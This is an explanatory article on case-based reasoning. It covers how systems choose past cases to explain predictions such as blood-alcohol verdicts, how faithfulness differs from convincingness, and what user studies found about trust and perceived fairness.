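# Explaining decisions by past cases, and auditing the memories of AI agents

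## What does it mean to explain a decision by a past case?

Case-based reasoning (CBR) is a method in artificial intelligence for solving a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. A CBR system keeps a collection of cases, called a case base. Each case contains one past problem, what someone decided about it, and often the outcome. People reason this way too. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, gives the example of a tax lawyer who wants a "home office" deduction for a client. The lawyer points to cases in which the deduction was allowed and argues that they resemble the client's situation more than the cases in which it was not.

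The method developed as an alternative to systems that reason by chaining general rules together. It assumes, as Leake explains, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem a system meets tend to recur. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake use the field's standard four steps, in which the system retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where the new problem differs, and retains the result as a new case.

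The system has a real record available when it answers, so it can show that record to the person who has to accept the answer. This is the simplest form of explanation by a past case.

### One prediction, a rule and a precedent

Researchers have returned many times to the small problem of deciding whether a person leaving a pub has drunk too much to drive. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, uses a case base of 85 people leaving a pub. Each case records five features (gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal, and duration of drinking) and the person's blood-alcohol level. About 52% of the people were over the limit.

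Suppose the system now has to judge a new drinker. The table lists him with four past drinkers. All five people are hypothetical, and so are the bands for amount and duration.

| | New drinker | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | man | man | man | woman | man |
| Frame size | medium | medium | medium | small | large |
| Amount (units) | 7–8 | 11–12 | 3–4 | 7–8 | 5–6 |
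| Meal | snack | snack | full meal | snack | snack |
| Duration (hours) | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Outcome | unknown | over | under | over | over |
| Similarity to new drinker | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row comes from a similarity measure, the rule that scores how alike two cases are. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, give a common one. For a past case $X$ and a new problem $Q$,

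$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Q)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{sim}_a(X_a,Q_a)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where $a$ runs over the features, $w_a$ is the weight of each feature, and $\mathrm{sim}_a$ compares the two cases on that feature alone. For a feature with categories, $\mathrm{sim}_a$ is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they differ. Gates and colleagues gave every feature the same weight, and with equal weights the score is simply the share of features that match. Case A matches on four out of five.

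Case A is therefore the nearest neighbour, the stored case with the highest similarity to the new problem. Case B is the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with the opposite outcome. The simplest system copies the nearest neighbour's outcome and predicts "over the limit". A more cautious one lets several neighbours vote, weighting each vote by its similarity. With three voters, A and either C or D contribute 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for "over" and B contributes 0.6 for "under", so the prediction is the same.

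The system could explain this to the drinker with a rule or with a past case. An illustrative rule is that a man of medium frame who drinks seven units or more in under three hours is over the limit. A case-based explanation would instead describe a man who had the drinker's build, ate and drank over the same stretch of time, and was over the limit when he left the pub.

The drinker can doubt whether a rule is any good, but a past case makes no general claim to dispute, and the man in case A really was over the limit. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, see this use of real evidence as the method's great strength. The drinker can still doubt whether case A is enough like his own. A rule names the conditions that matter, whereas a bare case leaves the reader to work out which of its features are relevant, and Nugent and Cunningham pass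 on a warning that some of them may even count against the prediction. Both men in the example had a snack, which if anything makes it less likely that they were over the limit than if they had eaten nothing. Readers do seem to like cases, though. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, found that case-based explanations of blood-alcohol predictions scored significantly better than rule-based ones.

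### Three things a cited case can be

A cited case can relate to the decision in quite different ways, but it always looks the same to the drinker, who is told about someone similar and what happened in that person's case.

The past case shown as an explanation can be the actual basis of the decision. This happens when the system copies the outcome of its nearest neighbour, case A, and then shows case A to the user.

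A past case shown as an explanation can be a justification that the system picked for the reader. Cummins and Bridge's system first predicts the outcome by a vote among neighbours, then runs another search for the case to display. Their explanations aim at "justification", which means supporting the answer and convincing the user that it is correct, rather than "transparency", which means explaining how the system found it. They also argue that the nearest neighbour is often the wrong case to show. If a friend in a bar wants to convince you that you are too drunk to drive, her best precedent (short of someone exactly like you) is a person who had drunk a bit less than you, or weighed more, and was still over the limit. In the table that is case D, a bigger man who drank less over a longer time. The simplest system, which copies the nearest neighbour, would not have used D to make its prediction.

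The past case can also be an example that one program finds afterwards for a decision made by another. Nugent and Cunningham trained a neural network, a model whose workings are hard to read, to predict blood-alcohol levels. A separate procedure, which plays no part in the prediction, makes small changes to the new drinker's details to estimate which features matter most for similar drinkers. It then searches the network's training data for the closest case, giving those features more weight. In one example, the network predicted a level of 26 for a man of 79 kg who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, with lunch. The procedure found a man of 70 kg who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes, also with lunch, and whose level was 21. A short accompanying text attributed his lower level to the longer duration and the smaller amount.

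The justification picked for the reader and the example found for another system are both post-hoc explanations by the usual definition, because a separate process produces them after the decision is made.

The computer scientist Jonathan Dodge argued in 2022 that it is a bad idea to explain by cases unless the system decides by nearest neighbours or something similar. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies that this depends on what the explanation is for. If the past case is accurate, and similar problems in the domain have similar solutions, then a precedent gives some assurance that the answer is right, however the system arrived at it. The drinker learns something useful, that people like him tend to be over the limit, but he gets no reason to trust the system next time. For that, Leake says, the criteria that retrieve the case have to be tied to the factors that drive the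 system's decisions. Leake seems right to separate these two uses, but he concedes a good deal to Dodge, since a reader usually cannot tell from the case alone whether its retrieval was tied to those factors.

### Convincing and faithful

Convincingness is how far an explanation persuades people that a decision is right, whether or not it is. Researchers measure it by asking people. Gates and colleagues, for example, asked "Is the provided explanation convincing?" and used a five-point scale for the answers. Writers on language technology call much the same property plausibility or persuasiveness, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

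An explanation by a past case is faithful to the extent that the case caused the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process. One test it describes is to erase the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. The same test applies directly to a cited case.

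We can run the test by hand on the table. If we delete case A, the system that copies its nearest neighbour will copy case B, which was under the limit, so the prediction flips. Citing case A was therefore a faithful explanation. It is not a very convincing one, though, because any reader will notice that the man in case A drank about four units more than the new drinker, which explains why he was over the limit. The similarity measure counts a difference in the amount drunk as one mismatch out of five, no worse than a different meal, so it picked a precedent that a sensible person would dismiss.

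Suppose the same system now shows case D, in which a larger man drank less over a longer time and was still over the limit. This precedent makes the explanation convincing, but the explanation is unfaithful because deleting D from the case base would not change the prediction.

With three voters, deleting case A leaves B, C and D. B contributes 0.6 for "under", while C and D together contribute 0.8 for "over", so the prediction stays the same. Case A was therefore not necessary to the result, even though it had the largest vote. In practice faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should grade it instead of asking whether an explanation is strictly faithful. The deletion test is harder to apply to the neural network. Deleting a past drinker from the library of examples changes what the reader sees but does not change the trained network. To find out whether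 that drinker influenced the prediction, one would have to train the network again without him, which the search for an example does not do.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Here a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would trust it without good reason. Six years later, measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, and that their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

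### Why researchers called these systems transparent

Even so, people in the field have often described case-based systems as transparent by nature. Gates and colleagues call the method "intrinsically interpretable" because a system can explain its decisions by presenting the cases they rest on. Nugent and Cunningham speak of "an inherent transparency". The idea goes back at least to Leake's 1996 chapter, which argues that neural networks could not explain their decisions and that rule-based systems could only point to rules the user might not understand or accept. According to the chapter, a case-based system could show actual prior cases, which would give the user "compelling support" for its conclusions.

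The claim has some merit, because a system that stores whole episodes and reasons from them has less to translate into human terms than a network does. But the claim also assumes several things.

Explaining a decision by a past case assumes, among other things, that the case is an accurate record. If the man in case A forgot to report two of his drinks, the case base holds a misleading precedent, and explaining how the system retrieved the case won't reveal the error. A collection of "real" cases may also include artificial ones. Nugent and Cunningham added examples of people who had drunk nothing to their training data so that the network would learn this situation properly. One of their sample explanations cites a man who spent 200 minutes drinking zero units, which may well be one of the added examples.

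The table also doesn't show why the system retrieved this case and not another. It lists the features and outcomes, but the order of the neighbours depends on the weights, which do not appear in any case. If the amount drunk has four times the weight of any other feature, case C, the small woman, becomes the nearest neighbour. It matches on two features and scores 5/8 = 0.625, while case A matches on four and drops to 4/8 = 0.5. Nugent and Cunningham credit the method with inherent transparency, but later concede that such systems are "not wholly transparent", because much knowledge of the domain can be built into the similarity measure.

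The claim also assumes that the cited case determined the answer. This is always true when the system copies one neighbour's answer. The assumption is weaker when several neighbours vote, as the deletion test showed, or when the system revises the old solution to fit the new problem, because the answer then depends partly on the revision. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, and their advice applies here too. They cite attention mechanisms, a component of many language models that some researchers considered self-explanatory until later tests cast doubt on this.

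Even a case that meets all three conditions can support a bad answer. In a 2022 paper, Leake adds that explaining by cases only makes sense where reasoning by cases does, which requires good cases, a case base that covers the problem, and a domain in which similar problems have similar solutions. His counterexample comes from a study of car-insurance decisions, where an explanation justified a customer's rating by citing a similar driver who later had an accident. Accidents depend largely on chance, more than blood alcohol does, so a reader has good reason to give little weight to one similar driver.

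AI agents are a newer kind of system that also acts on recorded experience. An agent is a language model, a program that generates text, set up to take actions over many steps, for example by using software tools. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve with practice while the underlying model stays fixed. After a task, such an agent may store a transcript, the full record of what it observed and did, or a note, a short lesson drawn from one or more episodes. When a new task arrives, it retrieves some of these memories and adds them to the model's input. The memories resemble a case base, and they are often in ordinary English. However, no formula computes the agent's answer from the outcomes of retrieved memories, as the vote does for the drinkers. The model produces its action from everything in the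 input and what it learned in training, so a memory may affect the action a lot or not at all. Zhao and colleagues test this much as the deletion test does for cases, by emptying, scrambling or replacing the stored experience and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

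## How does a system choose which case to show?

Suppose a man has drunk 6 units and a system judges him to be over the limit. The table shows three past drinkers who match him on gender, weight, meal and duration, and differ only in how much they drank. All four cases are invented.

| Past drinker | Outcome | Similarity | Explanation utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank 6.5 units | over | 0.995 | 0.96 |
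| Drank 5 units | over | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Drank 4 units | under | 0.98 | 0 |

The similarity column comes from the weighted formula in the previous section. For a numeric feature, Cummins and Bridge use $\mathrm{sim}_a = 1 - |X_a - Q_a|/\mathrm{range}_a$, where the range is the gap between the largest and smallest allowed values (20 units in this example). The man who drank 6.5 units scores 0.975 on amount and 1 on the other four features, for an average of 0.995. He is the nearest neighbour, so the simplest system would show his case.

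The man who drank more is a weak precedent, because the new drinker can reply that he drank less. Perhaps men of this build cross the limit at 6.2 units, in which case 6 units would be legal. The man who drank 5 units is a stronger precedent, because the new drinker is a clearer case of being over the limit than he was. If 5 units put that man over the limit, and drinking more never lowers a person's blood alcohol, then a man who is otherwise the same and drank 6 units must be over it too.

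The similarity measure misses this because it takes the absolute value of the difference, so half a unit more counts the same as half a unit less. That is reasonable for making a prediction, since a close case on either side is a good guide. But when the aim is to support a verdict already reached, the direction matters. The best precedent, short of an identical one, lies between the new problem and the decision boundary, where the outcome changes.

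### Scoring cases by how well they explain

Doyle, Cunningham, Bridge and Rahman turned this idea into a method in 2004 and named it explanation-oriented retrieval. The system predicts the outcome $c$ in the usual way. It then searches the case base again, scoring each past case $X$ by its explanation utility, which Cummins and Bridge write as

$$\mathrm{Exp}(X,Q,c)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } X \text{ had a different outcome from } c\\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{exp}_a(X_a,Q_a,c)}{\sum_a w_a} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

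This is the similarity formula with $\mathrm{exp}_a$ in place of $\mathrm{sim}_a$. The new term depends on the predicted outcome as well as on the two values. A domain expert draws a curve for each feature and each outcome. For the amount drunk and the verdict "over", the curve is high when the past drinker had less than the new one. It falls gently as the gap widens, because someone who drank far less is less comparable, and it falls steeply when the past drinker had more. For "under", the curve is higher when the past drinker had more.

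The utilities in the table come from an invented curve that subtracts 0.05 for each unit below the query's amount and 0.4 for each unit above it. The man who drank 5 units scores 0.95 on amount and 0.99 overall, and the man who drank 6.5 drops to 0.96 overall, so the system shows the man who drank 5. In an early test by the method's inventors, one expert preferred the utility-chosen case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

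How fast utility should fall with distance depends on the domain. For decisions about bronchiolitis, a viral infection of young children, Cummins and Bridge report that experts wanted utility to drop sharply as the gap in the children's ages grew. Drawing these curves takes work, because an expert needs ten of them for just five features and two outcomes, and a medical record can have many more features.

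### When a past case forces the answer

In his doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, Doyle describes cases chosen this way as forming an a fortiori ("with stronger reason") argument. Lawyers have long argued from precedent like this, and the philosopher John Horty gave the practice a formal theory. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses definitions of this kind, in which a past case is a triple $(s, X, x)$. Here $s$ is the set of facts, each favouring one side, $x$ is the outcome, and $X$ is the reason, meaning the facts favouring $x$ on which the court based its decision.

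Write $s^-$ for the facts in $s$ that favoured the losing side. The decision established that $X$ outweighs $s^-$. Adding facts to $X$ or removing facts from $s^-$ can only strengthen the winning side. So for a new situation $F$, with $F^-$ as the facts in it that count against $x$, the old case forces the outcome $x$ when

$$X \subseteq F \quad\text{and}\quad F^- \subseteq s^-.$$

A precedent settles a new case when everything the earlier court relied on is present again and nothing speaks against the outcome that the earlier court had not already outweighed. Suppose a court allowed the home-office deduction for a room used only for work, even though the taxpayer also had a desk at her employer's office. A new client uses his room only for work and has no other desk. A court that refused him would have to rely on some reason $Y$ drawn from $F^-$, and would thereby rank $Y$ above $X$. But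 $Y$ also belongs to $s^-$, which the earlier court ranked below $X$. The two decisions would contradict each other, and the theory requires every new decision to leave the case base consistent. If the new client's children also sleep in the room, the precedent no longer settles the matter, because the earlier court never weighed that opposing fact.

Amounts and durations vary by degree, so a system cannot treat them as facts that are either present or absent. Van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij deal with such features in *Hierarchical a fortiori reasoning with dimensions*. A past case with outcome $x$ forces $x$ for the new problem if the new problem favours $x$ at least as strongly as the past case does on every feature.

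Only case D in the previous section's table of drinkers meets this condition. Compared with the new drinker, he was a larger man who drank less over a longer time, after the same snack, and he was still over the limit. The drinker in case A drank more than the new drinker, and the one in case C was smaller and drank the same amount faster. The drinker in case B was under the limit, but he drank less and ate more, so his case cannot force "under". Case D settles the question, but its similarity score of 0.4 was the joint lowest of the four, so a system that shows only the nearest neighbour would not show it.

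Explanation utility is looser than the legal condition because it averages over the features, while the legal condition must hold for each one. A past drinker who had much less alcohol than the new drinker but weighed ten kilos less could score well on utility, and the new drinker could fairly object that lighter people get drunk faster.

"Forces" is also too strong a word outside the law. A court has a duty to decide consistently with its precedents, but no such duty determines whether a drinker is over the limit. For drinkers, the argument holds only if each feature pushes the result in a known direction and the record omits nothing important. Real data can also contradict itself. One man may have drunk more than another, on an emptier stomach, and been under the limit while the other was over. These two past cases can then force opposite answers for the same new person.

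Cummins and Bridge point out that choosing cases near the boundary makes errors in the data more dangerous. If the man in the table who reported drinking 5 units had really drunk 8, the error would make him look like a marginal case, so the system would pick him.

### Features that count against the verdict

Even a well-chosen case can mislead a reader about why it supports the verdict. David McSherry warned, in work from 2003 and 2004, that some of the case's features may count against the prediction. For example, if the new drinker and his precedent both had a full meal, a reader may take the match as support for "over", even though the meal counts against it.

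McSherry's remedy was a system named ProCon, which tells the user which features support the prediction and which oppose it. Nugent and Cunningham explain that it identifies these features by fitting a naive Bayes model to all the past cases. This simple statistical model compares how common each feature value is under each outcome.

As an invented example, suppose 20% of people over the limit had eaten a full meal, compared with 50% of those under it. The meal then multiplies the odds of being over the limit by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so it opposes the verdict. If 60% of those over the limit had drunk ten units or more, compared with 15% of those under it, that feature multiplies the odds by 4 and supports the verdict. Starting from even odds, the two features together give odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of "over", or a probability of about 62%, which shows the reader that the verdict holds despite the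 meal.

A single model for the whole case base can miss how features interact, a point Nugent and Cunningham take from Sørmo and Cassens. Body weight normally affects blood alcohol, but not in someone who has drunk nothing. A single list of supporting and opposing features would still count a low weight towards "over" for a man who had drunk only water. Nugent and Cunningham found simple global models unsuitable for both blood alcohol and bronchiolitis.

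### The nearest unlike neighbour

A system can also show the most similar case that went the other way, called the nearest unlike neighbour. In the opening table, this is the man who drank 4 units and was under the limit. The term goes back at least to a 1995 paper by Dasarathy, cited in the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023). The 1995 paper's title presents the idea as an aid to estimating confidence in a decision. If a drinker much like the new one was under the limit, the verdict "over" is less certain than if every similar drinker was over.

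A contrasting case can also show which differences matter. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) reason in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* that when two similar cases end differently, the features on which they differ must account for it, unless the data are noisy. The men who drank 4 and 5 units differ only in amount, so the limit for people like them lies between those amounts. This works best when the two cases differ in only one respect. In the previous section's table, the new drinker and his nearest unlike neighbour, case B, differ in both amount and meal, so the reader cannot tell which change would have kept him under the limit.

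Gates and colleagues expected this kind of counterexample to help people judge how far a precedent applies, but participants in their study rated it lower than the nearest neighbour alone.

A system can also use the nearest unlike neighbour without showing it to the reader. Cummins and Bridge use it to locate the boundary instead of drawing utility curves. The simplest version of their method, KLEOR, finds the nearest unlike neighbour, then shows the case most similar to that neighbour among those with the predicted outcome. In the table, the nearest unlike neighbour is the man who drank 4 units, so KLEOR shows the man who drank 5, the same case selected using the invented curve.

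This shortcut can go wrong. Suppose the case base also holds a man who drank 6.2 units and was under the limit, while most people around him were over. He is now the nearest unlike neighbour, and a search between him and the new drinker would lead towards people who drank more than 6 units, away from the real boundary. Cummins and Bridge therefore skip any unlike neighbour that is closer than the new problem to the nearest case with the predicted outcome. Here that case is the man who drank 6.5 units. He is 0.3 units from the man who drank 6.2 and 0.5 units from the new drinker, so the search skips the man who drank 6.2 and returns to the man who drank 4.

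Cummins and Bridge's tests on data from 127 pub-goers suggest that methods that look for a case between the problem and the boundary can often choose different cases. Across 4,200 test predictions, explanation-oriented retrieval chose the same case as any given version of KLEOR only 4% to 6% of the time, while the versions of KLEOR agreed with one another in 53% to 64% of predictions. Cummins and Bridge suspect that the hand-drawn curves did not suit the domain. Either way, the precedent the drinker sees depends heavily on how the designer defined a good one.

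### Telling the reader why the case is relevant

A system may use domain knowledge to retrieve a case that the reader doesn't have. For example, a reader who does not know that lighter people get drunk faster may not notice that a heavier precedent makes the argument stronger. To address this problem, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009) examine two frameworks that choose cases by their usefulness as explanations: explanation-oriented retrieval and the knowledge-light explanation framework. The second uses local logistic regression to help the reader understand the effects of the differences between the precedent and the current case.

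Logistic regression estimates the probability $p$ of an outcome from a weighted sum of the features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_a \beta_a Q_a$$

"Local" means that the weights $\beta_a$ describe only the region around the new problem, so they can differ from one drinker to the next. If the past case and the new problem differ on feature $a$, the effect of that difference is $\beta_a(X_a-Q_a)$. If $\beta$ for the amount drunk is 0.8 per unit (an invented value), the man who drank 5 units had log-odds 0.8 lower than the new drinker. The system can then explain that this man drank less, which made him less likely to be over the limit, but that he was over it anyway.

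Nugent and Cunningham had already used linear regression to explain predicted blood-alcohol levels in this way. In one example, the network predicted a level of 12 for an 85 kg man who drank 4.9 units in an hour after lunch. The cited man matched him except that he weighed 80 kg, and his level was 14. The accompanying text explained that the cited man's lower weight raised his level, so the difference helps explain the prediction instead of seeming to contradict it slightly.

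The text can only be as good as the local model behind it. In the example of the 79 kg man from the previous section, the precedent weighed 9 kg less, but the text did not mention the difference because its effect in the model was too small to matter. A reader has no way to check that. Cummins and Bridge watched an expert struggle to compare cases with 14 features each, which is a reason to show fewer features, but they warn that a reader who notices that some are missing may suspect that the system is hiding something.

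### What the choice costs

A case chosen to persuade need not be the one that produced the decision, as the deletion test showed for case D. The man who drank 5 units also has no effect on the decision if the system copies only its nearest neighbour, the man who drank 6.5. His case would count if the system took a vote among the three nearest, but in a larger case base three other drinkers would probably be closer.

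Cummins and Bridge concede that their explanations could be called untrue to the predictions they explain, but reply that the loss of fidelity is not major and that people found the explanations quite convincing. The first point has some merit, since KLEOR draws its precedents from the same case base as the predictions, with the same similarity measure. The second doesn't answer the objection, because a convincing explanation can still be unfaithful.

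The search for a persuasive case also takes the prediction as given. Explanation utility is zero for every case with a different outcome, so if the system wrongly decides that a sober man is over the limit, it will look for the most persuasive case of someone who was over and ignore similar people who were not. A case that meets the a fortiori condition is good evidence however the system found it, provided that its record is accurate and each feature affects the outcome in the assumed direction. But explanation-oriented retrieval requires only that the outcomes match, so the system will show a case even when none meets the condition. KLEOR falls back on the nearest case with the predicted outcome when it finds no suitable one, which happened in 20% to 41% of test predictions, depending on the version.

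Even when a system is said to show the plain nearest neighbour, a person without access to the stored cases cannot easily check that it does, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out.

A persuasive precedent can also hide a close vote. Cummins and Bridge imagine two neighbours that vote "over" with a similarity of 0.4 each and a third that votes "under" with 0.75, so "over" wins by 0.8 to 0.75. They argue that an explanation that hides this uncertainty would be misleading, and in some domains dangerous. They suggest showing a supporting case for each competing outcome, which would probably persuade fewer people that the answer is right but would let users see how close the vote was.

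## Do people find cited cases convincing?

Showing the cases on both sides of a close vote would probably make an explanation less persuasive, but this is a guess, as is the older belief that a real past case persuades people better than a rule. Researchers have rarely tested such guesses. In 2021, Gates and Leake surveyed sixteen projects on explaining case-based systems and found tests with human participants in only five. According to a review quoted in Dodge's *Position* (2022), the paper that Leake was answering, fewer than five of 1,102 papers on explanation by example had adequate user tests.

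### The first studies

Gates and Leake believe Cunningham and colleagues ran the first study of this kind, in 2003. In that study, 37 participants saw predictions of whether a pub-goer was over the alcohol limit. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule, or no explanation, and the participants rated how convincing it was. Cases scored well above rules.

That result comes from comparing one case-based system, which the researchers had built themselves, with one set of rules. The rules may have been less convincing because they were awkward, and most adults already have some experience of the subject to judge by. A later paper by Nugent and Cunningham, one of whom also worked on the 2003 study, claims only that cases are more convincing than rules "in some domains".

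Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, studied how users respond when a system's explanations include doubts about its predictions. Their system showed a retrieved case, a short description of how it differed from the new problem, and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system added a counterexample and described how the features of both cases affected the prediction. In a preliminary evaluation with twelve people, users cared that the system was right, and caveats seemed to reduce their confidence.

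Twelve people is a very small sample. If the finding holds, a designer who judges explanations by how confident users feel will see the caveat as a defect and remove it, even though a caveat is meant to lower confidence in an uncertain prediction.

### A harder decision

Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, tested a system that advised doctors on whether to admit a child with bronchiolitis or send the child home. Doctors at Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, tried it during the bronchiolitis season. Each recommendation came with a past patient's case (chosen by explanation utility), a text on the points for and against, and a confidence estimate. Doyle and Cunningham concluded that the explanations made the system more useful to practitioners.

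The journal version of this work, written with the emergency physician Paul Walsh, also covered blood alcohol and a third domain, an "e-clinic". According to Gates and colleagues, people found cases useful in all three domains but favoured the utility-chosen cases only for bronchiolitis. Doyle's team suggested that bronchiolitis is more complex, which makes it harder to see the direction of each feature's effect. This is plausible, because it is easy to see that a man who drank half a unit more is a slightly weak precedent, and to allow for it. It is less obvious how to allow for a difference in a baby's heart rate after treatment, so a case that already lies on the right side of the new patient saves the doctor some work.

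Gates and Leake's survey lists one study in which 106 domain experts judged their confidence in the system and whether the case was appropriate. In another, 14 experts compared the nearest neighbour with the utility-chosen case. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, by Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, describes a test of the tool from the first study with 12 clinicians and 109 patients, so the 106 "experts" may be 106 evaluations of patients by a much smaller number of doctors.

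Walsh and colleagues print a sample of what the doctors read. The system recommended admitting a child and cited an older child whom doctors had admitted despite a better response to treatment. This is an a fortiori argument, since the case for admitting a younger child who responded less well is stronger. The text then listed three features that weakened the argument because the new patient looked healthier on each. One was a lower heart rate after treatment, yet the accompanying table gave both children a heart rate of 129. Rounding may have hidden a small difference, but a doctor who compared the text with the table would have seen a discrepancy.

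The 12 clinicians rated the prediction, the cited case and the text on a five-point scale. Two specialists who had published research on bronchiolitis then rated the same printouts. Walsh and colleagues measured agreement with the statistic κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers had hoped for a κ above 0.6. It was 0.49, or moderate, for the predicted decision, but agreement on the value of the cited case and of the text was only fair or poor. The specialists also gave consistently lower scores than the doctors who had treated the children.

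The same precedent convinced one doctor and not another, and the people who knew most about the disease were the least impressed. The doctors saw each printout only on their next shift, so the tool couldn't influence the children's care. Because they rated the cited cases after making their own decisions, their ratings don't show whether a case would have changed their minds.

### Four ways to show the same drinker

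Gates and colleagues again used the pub scenario in their 2023 study, the most detailed test of how to present a case. They recruited 110 people and kept the data of the 89 who correctly completed all 12 trials. In each trial, the participant entered the details of one pub-goer into a system, which predicted whether that person was over the limit and explained the prediction. The participant then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision ("goodness"), whether it was convincing, and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions.

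Every participant saw four presentations, three times each:

- the nearest neighbour alone;
- the nearest neighbour with a table of similarities and differences;
- the nearest neighbour with the same comparison in sentences;
- the nearest neighbour with a counterexample, the nearest unlike neighbour.

The researchers also varied how the system found the case. Twenty-six people entered all five features in one form, and the other 63 used conversational systems, which ask one question at a time. For 30 of the 63, a decision tree ordered the questions to reach a single best match quickly. The other 33 were asked first about the amount drunk and the meal, which predict the outcome best individually, and then about the rest in arbitrary order. Gates and colleagues expected the questions to raise ratings, because users could see part of the retrieval as it happened.

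The retrieval procedure made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. The presentation had a modest effect (η² between 0.05 and 0.07), accounting for roughly 5% to 7% of the variation in ratings once other sources of variation are set aside. Almost all of the difference came from the counterexample, which lowered the scores. The table shows how many points higher than the counterexample each other presentation scored, using the midpoint of the confidence interval for each significant difference.

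| Lead over the counterexample presentation | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | not significant | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| With a comparison table | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| With a comparison in sentences | 0.37 | not significant | 0.25 |

When Gates and colleagues controlled for how similar the cited case was and whether the prediction was wrong, all three presentations scored higher than the counterexample on all three questions. Neither the comparison table nor the sentences scored significantly higher than the nearest neighbour alone, so the introduction's claim that the table is helpful on every criterion is true only relative to the counterexample.

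Gates and colleagues suggest that the counterexample did badly because the most similar supporting case is the most compelling in an everyday domain, and that experts in a harder domain might make better use of a contrast. Doyle's team similarly found in 2006 that the nearest unlike neighbour had little effect overall but was useful to people who thought the recommendation was wrong.

Another, simpler explanation is that a counterexample is evidence against the verdict, so it should make the verdict less convincing. In this study that may have been the right response, because Gates and colleagues chose the 12 drinkers so that the system would be wrong about roughly half of them. The published analysis does not show whether the counterexample lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for right ones, so the averages cannot distinguish a useful warning from confusion.

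Participants did not know which predictions were wrong. Whether the prediction was wrong had a significant effect on all three ratings, and the similarity of the cited case had one on convincingness and trust. The results suggest that participants gave lower scores to wrong predictions and to less similar cases, but Gates and colleagues write that they "cannot definitively state this" and leave it for further study.

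Another reason for caution is that everyone saw the same 12 drinkers in the same order. Only about six of the drinkers had wrong predictions, and if those six were unusual in some other way, the effect of that difference would look like an effect of the errors.

### Cases and fairness

People have rated cases much less favourably when asked whether an automated decision about a person was fair. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that used four styles of explanation in scenarios including loans and car insurance. A case-based explanation described a similar earlier customer and what happened to her. A sensitivity-based explanation showed which changes to a person's details would have altered the decision. An input-influence explanation listed how strongly each feature counted, and a demographic explanation gave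 the outcomes for people in the same categories.

Dodge quotes their finding that people consistently judged decisions less appropriate and the process less fair with case-based explanations than with sensitivity explanations. Case-based explanations occasionally did worse than the other styles on these measures too. In the loans scenario, people also thought the outcome was less deserved.

Dodge and four colleagues got the same ranking in 2019, using the same four styles to explain a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Their case-based explanations reported how many past defendants had the same recorded features and what share of them had reoffended. Participants judged this style the least fair. Some said it revealed little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion, or that it relied on too few people. One objected to comparing a defendant with only 22 others,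 of whom little more than half had reoffended.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical defendants had the label that the explanation was supposed to support. This can happen because the model did not make its predictions by looking up identical defendants, so their labels did not have to match its predictions.

These findings do not contradict the 2003 study, though they seem to point the other way. Cunningham and colleagues compared cases with rules, while the fairness studies compared cases with three other styles of explanation, so a case could do better than a rule and still do worse than a statement of what would have changed the decision. Participants also answered different questions. Someone can be convinced that a pub-goer is drunk because a similar man was, and still think it unfair to charge one driver more because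 another had an accident.

A low fairness score may also mean that the explanation helped people see a problem. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 systematic review, reports that case-based and sensitivity-based explanations in the 2019 study were better at exposing differences in fairness between individual decisions. Input-influence and demographic explanations made people more confident that they understood the model, which led them to see it as fairer. For someone whose job is to find unfair decisions, the less popular case-based and sensitivity-based styles would be more useful.

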